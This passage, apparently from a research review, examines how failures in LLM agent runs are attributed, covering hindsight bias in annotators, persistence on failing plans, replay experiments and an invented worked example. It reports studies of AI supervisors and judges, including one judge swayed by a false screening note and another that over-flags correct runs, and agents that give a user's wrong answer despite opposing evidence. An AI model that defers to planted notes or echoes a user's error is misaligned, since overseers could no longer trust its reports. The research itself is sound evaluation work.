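The best result for finding the step was therefore only slightly better than chance. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) has since found the right step in 46.0 per cent of the automatically generated systems, up from a best of 25.5 per cent in the original paper, and in 29.1 per cent of the hand-built ones, up from 13.8 per cent. But these scores measure agreement with experts who knew that every run had failed, so a model could score better partly by reproducing their hindsight.

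In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) label each run with any of 14 kinds of failure instead of choosing a single step. They applied the scheme to 1,642 runs. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, human annotators scored 0.88 with each other, and a model annotator scored 0.77. They put step repetition at 15.7 per cent and mismatches between reasoning and action at 13.2 per cent. These labels describe behaviour and don't imply that the repetition caused the failure. The main text doesn't mention hiding the outcome from the annotators.

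In several other benchmarks, the annotators knew whether the run had failed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gave three people complete records of failed runs and asked them to identify the responsible agent and the step where the failure began. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to be responsible for a failure, but its annotators saw the correct answer and whether the run had reached it. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators used the evaluation results to help locate the failure. They didn't count individual failed searches as errors, because trying different wording is a reasonable way to search.

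Annotators often agree about what went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three chose exactly the same point in 74 per cent of cases, and at least two did in 96 per cent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agreement on the step was lower, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High agreement shows that annotators apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't rule out hindsight, because a bias that pushes every annotator towards the same step also increases agreement.

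Some researchers define the task of explaining agent failures so that it excludes successful runs. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a formula in which a successful run has no responsible step by definition. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its categories only from incorrect runs and acknowledges that it may miss problems in correct ones.

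Other work comes closer to local rationality. *TRAJDEBUG* tells its model that the run failed, but also instructs it to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, ties each diagnosis to the information available when the agent decided. It also allows the answer "unknown" when nobody can isolate the cause, so a reader doesn't have to blame the model for a broken tool.

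### Does knowing the outcome change the judgement?

A direct test would give all readers the same log, tell a random half that the run had failed and the other half that it had succeeded, and ask whether the agent should have changed course at step 10. There seems to be no such published experiment on agent logs, with either people or models as readers. The experiments on anaesthesiologists and students suggest that people would judge the "failed" run more harshly, but they don't show how large the effect would be with agent logs.

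*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how knowing the outcome changes judgments of an agent's actions. Model judges ranked the same actions with only the history up to each action and with the full run. When the judges saw the full run, an action's rank moved by an average of 3.30 positions. However, they had learned much more than whether the run succeeded, and some of the changes were probably improvements. In a task to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, one judge gave preparatory steps low scores at first, then raised the scores when it saw that the heating depended on those steps.

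Later events are good evidence of whether an action helped, but they can't show whether it was reasonable when the agent took it. An attribution benchmark that reveals the whole run can help engineers find a step to fix without showing that the agent had any reason to act differently.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) illustrates how someone else's verdict can affect a judge. Two AI judges checked the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from an earlier screening that something was wrong. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is only one example, and the note was false, whereas an investigator who is told that a run failed has usually been told the truth. But it shows that a judge can confirm the facts for itself and still defer to what it has been told about the result.

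A reader who expects to find a fault may report one where there is none. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. One model judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs that contained them. It also flagged many of the original, correct runs. The judge flagged 84 per cent of runs with faults that spoiled the outcome, but this was only 39 percentage points more than it flagged among the originals. It flagged 45 per cent of runs with faults that didn't spoil the outcome, about 5 points more than among the originals. A report that a reviewer found plan continuation in most failed logs therefore also needs to say how often the reviewer found it in successful ones.

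Zhao and colleagues tested whether failure can be recognised before a run ends. Two people reviewed each of 1,184 failed runs, starting from a model's draft, and marked the decisive error using the full log. Half of these errors came by step 7. A separate model then read only the opening part of 600 runs, half of them successful, and judged whether each was already past recovery, without seeing how it ended. Its positive judgements were right 82 per cent of the time, but it caught at most 28.8 per cent of the lost runs and flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before the point of no return.

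Zhao and colleagues conclude that failure is "recognizable in hindsight but hard to catch in real time". The result suggests that many decisive errors looked ordinary when they happened. But people had the final say on the full logs, while a model read the partial logs and answered a different question, so the two readings differed in more than knowledge of the outcome. The model also did better when it knew the task's requirements, so some of what it missed came from not knowing the goal.

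Whether an agent fails may depend partly on chance. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took agents' records of diagnosing simulated patients, kept everything up to the last step, and generated the final diagnosis again, 2,000 times for each model. Most diagnoses stayed right or stayed wrong, but for weaker models a substantial minority of the records could lead to either a right or a wrong diagnosis. Two runs can therefore be identical until the last step and still end differently. A reviewer who found mistaken persistence only in the run that failed would be judging identical steps differently because of chance.

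### Repetition in successful and failed runs

Failed runs tend to be longer, which could mean that failing agents persist too much. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of programming tasks and found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 per cent longer than successful ones.

Differences in task difficulty could produce this pattern without any excess persistence. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on easy tasks and solves nine out of ten, and always takes 60 steps on hard tasks and solves one in ten. With equal numbers of each, its failures average 56 steps and its successes 24, even though it takes the same number of steps on a given task whether it succeeds or fails.

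The greater length of failed runs is poor evidence that persistence caused them to fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were longer overall for each of 19 coding agents. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took more steps than the unsuccessful ones, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. This doesn't show that persisting helps, because the comparison is between different agents. The stronger agents used 35 to 37 per cent of their steps to check their work and the weaker ones 12 to 19 per cent, so the extra steps may have been checks.

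The evidence on repetition is also mixed. *Inside the Scaffold* describes a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which failing coding agents repeated cycles of actions without adapting. But *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that repeated steps did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, repetition was common in both, at 71 per cent for successes and 59 per cent for failures. An agent may have a good reason to repeat a command, such as checking whether a service has restarted, so a count that includes such repeats is weak evidence of whether the agent was stuck.

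Errors are common in successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71 per cent of their 610 successful runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and the researchers suggest that agents should give up on a repair that takes much longer than a typical successful one. But part of this difference arises because a failed recovery can continue until the run ends, whereas a successful one stops when it works. To set a limit, an engineer would need to know how often a repair that has already taken six steps succeeds, and what resources another step would use.

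In the study, successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74 and 72 per cent), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92 per cent of the successful runs and 37 per cent of the failed ones, presumably counting only runs with a signal. This gap is weaker evidence that failing agents disregard warnings than it seems, because only responses before the point of no return counted. A successful run has no such point, so the agent had the whole run in which to respond. In the failed runs, 39 per cent of decisive errors left no step for recovery, and the median first visible sign came at step 16, after the median point of no return at step 12. Some of these agents may have responded to the first warning they received, but too late for the response to count.

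Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by cause. The category closest to a plan continuation error, continuing despite evidence that contradicts an assumption, accounts for only 4.1 per cent of failed runs, while acting on an unchecked assumption accounts for 30.7 per cent. But they assigned each run a single cause, based on the moment of the decisive error, so a run in which the agent made a bad assumption and then disregarded ten contrary messages counts only as an unchecked assumption. After the point of no return, the agent mostly repeated the same approach in 15 per cent of failed runs and tried to repair the wrong problem in another 24 per cent. If both behaviours count as mistaken persistence, it occurs in more than a third of failed runs, even though it is rarely the recorded cause. There are no equivalent figures for successful runs, in which an agent may have persisted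 in the same way until its approach worked.

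## How can a log be tested for mistaken persistence without using the outcome?

An engineer can keep hindsight out of a log review by deciding what counts as persistence before reading any logs, and then rerunning the decision to see what affects it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down which events count as a cue to change the plan, and what counts as keeping it.
2. Have reviewers mark the decision points in logs that stop at the cue, so that they don't know how the run ended.
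3. Count persistence in successful and failed runs alike.
4. Restore the agent's files and tools to their state at the decision point, and let the agent continue from there several times.
5. Give the same evidence to an agent that has no history with the plan, and compare how often each keeps it.
6. Force some agents to change the plan, and check whether they succeed more often.

### Cues and decision points

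Reviewers need a cue they can identify without judging whether the plan was good. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, uses a suitable one, which is that the agent's last action left its environment unchanged. An agent scores 2 if its reasoning recognizes this and it adapts, 1 if it adapts without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. A deliberate retry can earn full marks, so repetition alone doesn't count against the agent.

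The cue also has to be something the agent received, so the first clear cue in the website run described earlier is the error message at step 23, not the failed command at step 2.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, had three annotators label decisions that had no outcome. Each annotator read the titles and summaries returned by a web search and judged whether an agent should search again, open a page or answer. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed, including 245 in which the agent should search again. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the ambiguous cases, and ambiguity is one of the main reasons people keep to failing plans. An engineer could keep the disputed cases and report them separately.

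Reviewers may still guess the outcome from other clues. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked AI supervisors to watch runs of a simulated back office without telling them which would fail. It matched the successful and failed runs by task type and difficulty. But 18 of the 25 successful runs came from one model that had produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could have used that model's style as a clue. Taking successful and failed runs from the same model avoids this.

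The supervisor GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing runs after learning that they had failed, but the weakest of five at intervening while it watched. Its scores on these two tasks differed by 14.5 points on the same runs. Some of the gap may come from the rules, since a live supervisor could act only before an irreversible step and lost 5 points for each intervention. Still, a model's ability to explain a failure afterwards is poor evidence that it could have recognized the mistake in time.

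Hiding the outcome from reviewers makes their judgements fairer, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that even a blinded reader can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. To tell them apart, they argue, researchers have to restore the run partway through, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failure, and each found at most three that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent.

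### An invented example

Suppose a company has 200 logs from a coding agent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The engineer defines the cue as a test that fails three times with the same error after edits to the same file. The agent keeps its plan if it edits that file again without first looking for the cause elsewhere. Every run contains the cue, and reviewers who don't know the endings record what the agent did next:

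| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the plan | 60 | 72 | 45% |
| Changed the plan | 20 | 48 | 29% |

The agent persisted in 75 per cent of the 80 failures. That figure means little alone, because the agent also persisted in 60 per cent of the successes, which someone who read only the failures would miss. Across all runs, those with persistence failed more often than those without it, by 16 percentage points. If the two failure rates had been equal, the logs would have shown no link between persistence and failure.

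The link doesn't show that persistence caused the failures, because the tasks may have differed in difficulty. Suppose half were hard and half were easy:

| | Failure rate after keeping the plan | Failure rate after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 60% (50 of 84) | 63% (10 of 16) |
| Easy tasks | 21% (10 of 48) | 19% (10 of 52) |

Within each group, persistence makes almost no difference to how often the agent fails. The overall gap arises because the agent persists more often on hard tasks, which it fails more often anyway. But this doesn't rule out mistaken persistence, because the agent may change its plan mainly when the run is already going badly, which would hide any benefit from changing.

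The engineer therefore replays one decision point from each of the 100 hard runs, whether or not the run succeeded. She replays each point twice. In one replay, an agent continues with its full history. In the other, a new agent receives the same files, the same tool results and the original reasons for the plan, but no record of having carried it out. The agents with the full history keep the plan in 70 of 100 replays, and the new agents keep it in 40 of 100.

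This 30-point difference is plan continuation bias under the outcome-free definition given earlier. With 100 replays in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If newcomers had kept the plan just as often, the agent would not have shown the bias.

To find out whether persistence was a mistake, the engineer restores the 100 decision points again. She makes the agent keep its plan in one set of replays and try another approach in the other. It succeeds in 35 per cent of the replays when it keeps the plan and 50 per cent when it changes. Changing therefore works better on average at these points, although the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points. If forcing a change had not improved the results, the agent's persistence would not have counted as harmful on these tasks, even though its history affected its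 choice. The engineer also has to decide whether the gain is worth the extra computing time.

The two replay experiments also show how much a repair could raise the success rate, assuming a change of plan works equally well whether the agent chooses it or the engineer imposes it. Agents with the history would succeed 39.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 50), newcomers 44 per cent, and agents forced to change 50 per cent. Removing the effect of history would therefore add 4.5 percentage points, less than half of the possible 10.5, because newcomers also keep the plan too often even though they lack the history.

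### Running a fair replay

Canale and Soulis restore the run to just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action, and let the same agent continue five times. A replayed agent may succeed just because it gets a second try, so they do the same with the original action as a placebo and subtract its success rate. The best of 13 models at choosing a replacement action raised the success rate by 51.3 points.

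That figure doesn't estimate the usual benefit of changing a plan, because Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures in which the agent had rarely recovered by itself, and the models proposing repairs had access to the whole failed run. A test of mistaken persistence should sample decision points from all runs and use alternative plans based only on information the agent had at the time. One way to get such a plan is to give the same model the log up to that point and ask for its best alternative.

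An interruption can also help an agent regardless of its content. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents corrected their errors 78.7 per cent of the time after a correct hint, 46.3 per cent after a placebo hint and 35.6 per cent after no hint. If the engineer uses a message to force a change, she should compare its effect with that of a neutral message of the same length.

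The restored state may also be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, the differences disappeared. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final grades never differed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Still, an engineer should compare restored copies with the original run as well as with each other.

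A language model may act differently each time it runs, even from a perfectly restored state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that one pair of random continuations does not establish what a single action caused. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step under the same model and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts, though it validates this only on synthetic cases. Rerunning a task from the start adds more variation, so *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run fixed up to the decision and changes only what the model sees there.

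### Do language models become committed to a plan?

Most experiments based on human studies of sunk costs have found little or no effect in a model acting alone. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of Staw's investment task. The model, playing a financial executive, divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had already received $10 million. When that division had since done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if it had made the earlier investment itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Escalation of commitment would have led the model to give more when the earlier investment was its own.

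The model seemed to escalate under other conditions. When two copies decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was in charge. These results are uncertain because the average allocations reported for the two groups are inconsistent with the overall average. In another study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69 per cent of the budget on average. But the study had no comparison group without that history. The character also owned stock options tied to the division and had a divorce and college fees to worry about, so the model may have been following the character's incentives.

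*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the story was familiar or invented, and what personality the model should adopt. Mentioning an earlier investment made no difference in nine of the 12 combinations and changed the continuation rate by less than 2 percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points in humans. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

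In Bose's prompts, continuing had poor prospects and stopping was more cost-effective. Bowen's students also stopped investing when the feedback was clear and negative, so the null result may not extend to ambiguous situations. An agent's history also differs from a sentence about money already spent, because it fills the context with queries, results and half-finished work that can influence the next step.

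*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested a history of this kind. The agents answered questions about fictional events, such as which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Before an agent began, the researchers filled its context with ten search steps along a trail that led nowhere. In a control condition, the ten steps were about unrelated documents and had nearly the same length. The agent could then search or open documents, up to 12 actions in total, and the researchers checked whether any search returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

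The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of nine models and had no effect on the ninth, MiniMax M2.5. In Qwen3-Next, switching fell from 87 per cent to 23.5 per cent. In the other seven, it fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched at least 82 per cent of the time.

This comparison shows that the content of a history matters, not only its length, but the two histories also contained different information. An agent that had followed the wrong trail knew more names to search for on that trail. Xiao and Yu also ran a comparison closer to the fresh-start test, describing identical work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model. These agents may have stayed on the wrong trail because of what was in their context, regardless of whether it was presented as their own work.

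Zhang and colleagues found a different effect when they showed models the same irrelevant search results either as the output of the model's own search or as outside reference material. Almost all the models were roughly 15 to 30 per cent better at rejecting the results when they were presented as outside material. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar study by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user, tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 points more often after the move.

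The difference in format may explain the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model's own search appeared as a tool call, and opening a page often follows such a call. Xiao and Yu kept the format the same and changed only who had supposedly done the work. Format still matters in practice because real agents see their own work as tool calls, but its effect needn't involve anything like a person's reluctance to give up.

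Human bias terms may therefore fit language models badly. When Bose told gpt-oss-120B that it was in a well-known conformity experiment, its rate of agreeing with a wrong majority rose from 0 to 83.3 per cent. A model can evidently reproduce a human effect because the prompt names it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which people tend to stick with goals they should abandon, and concludes that models seldom select goals as humans do. "History effect" is a safer name for the 30-point difference in the invented example, because it doesn't imply pride, regret or any other human motive.

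### Other causes and their repairs

An agent with no history effect may still keep a bad plan. Each possible cause suggests a different change to the replay:

| Possible cause | Change in the replay | Repair if the change helps |
|---|---|---|
| History with the plan | Give the same evidence to a newcomer | Let a fresh copy of the model review the decision |
| Missed cue | Point out the cue without advising a change | Make tools report failures clearly |
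| Lost context | Put the missing text back | Keep warnings and their sources in summaries |
| Instruction to persist | Remove the instruction | Say when the agent should stop or reconsider |
| No better option | Offer other tools, or the option to stop | Let the agent stop and report, or ask for help |

An agent can miss a cue at several stages. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, a user suggested a wrong answer before the search began. GPT-5.6 Luna then retrieved evidence against that answer much less often. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved it but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but in 45 per cent of the cases where it did, it still gave the user's wrong answer.

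An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax M2.5 opened the opposing evidence more often. An engineer should therefore test a repair like this on the model it is meant to fix.

If the agent software has shortened the context, the cue may no longer be in it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that an agent has lost from evidence that it has but doesn't use. A summary can also change the meaning of a cue, for example by turning "not checked" into "verified". The paper recommends that summaries preserve the source, version and uncertainty of each item.

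Deleting an instruction to follow a plan may not stop an agent from following it. *From Plan to Action* (2026) removed the standard plan from coding agents' instructions, and the agents still followed it to a notable degree, perhaps because of their training. They also solved some problems they had failed with the plan, but much of this was random variation between runs.

Sometimes no plan would work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) told four models that some planning problems might be impossible. The models rarely recognized the impossible ones, and they kept trying to solve them. Forcing a change of plan on such a task can't raise the success rate, so the replay would appear to show no mistaken persistence. Measuring wasted effort as well would show that the agent should have stopped.

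If an agent's history does affect its decisions, the obvious fix is to have a fresh copy of the model review the work, but the benefit may be small. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that judged search results without seeing the agent's earlier work. On a benchmark of 165 questions, their system with GPT-4o scored 61.8 per cent with the filter and 59.4 per cent without it, a difference of four questions. They also found cases where hiding the context made the result worse.

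Removing history can do harm because it also removes information. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues took 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and let two other models continue from each. A truthful note about the error helped the models get 66 per cent of the remaining targets right, compared with 51 per cent with a neutral note. When the researchers instead left the wrong value in place but rewrote the record as if the agent had entered the correct one, the share fell from 50 to 44 per cent.

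The newcomer in a fresh-start comparison could be misled in the same way. If its handover omits an earlier error, it may keep a plan it would otherwise have dropped, and the engineer would underestimate the history effect. Omitting the reasons for the plan could make the engineer overestimate it.
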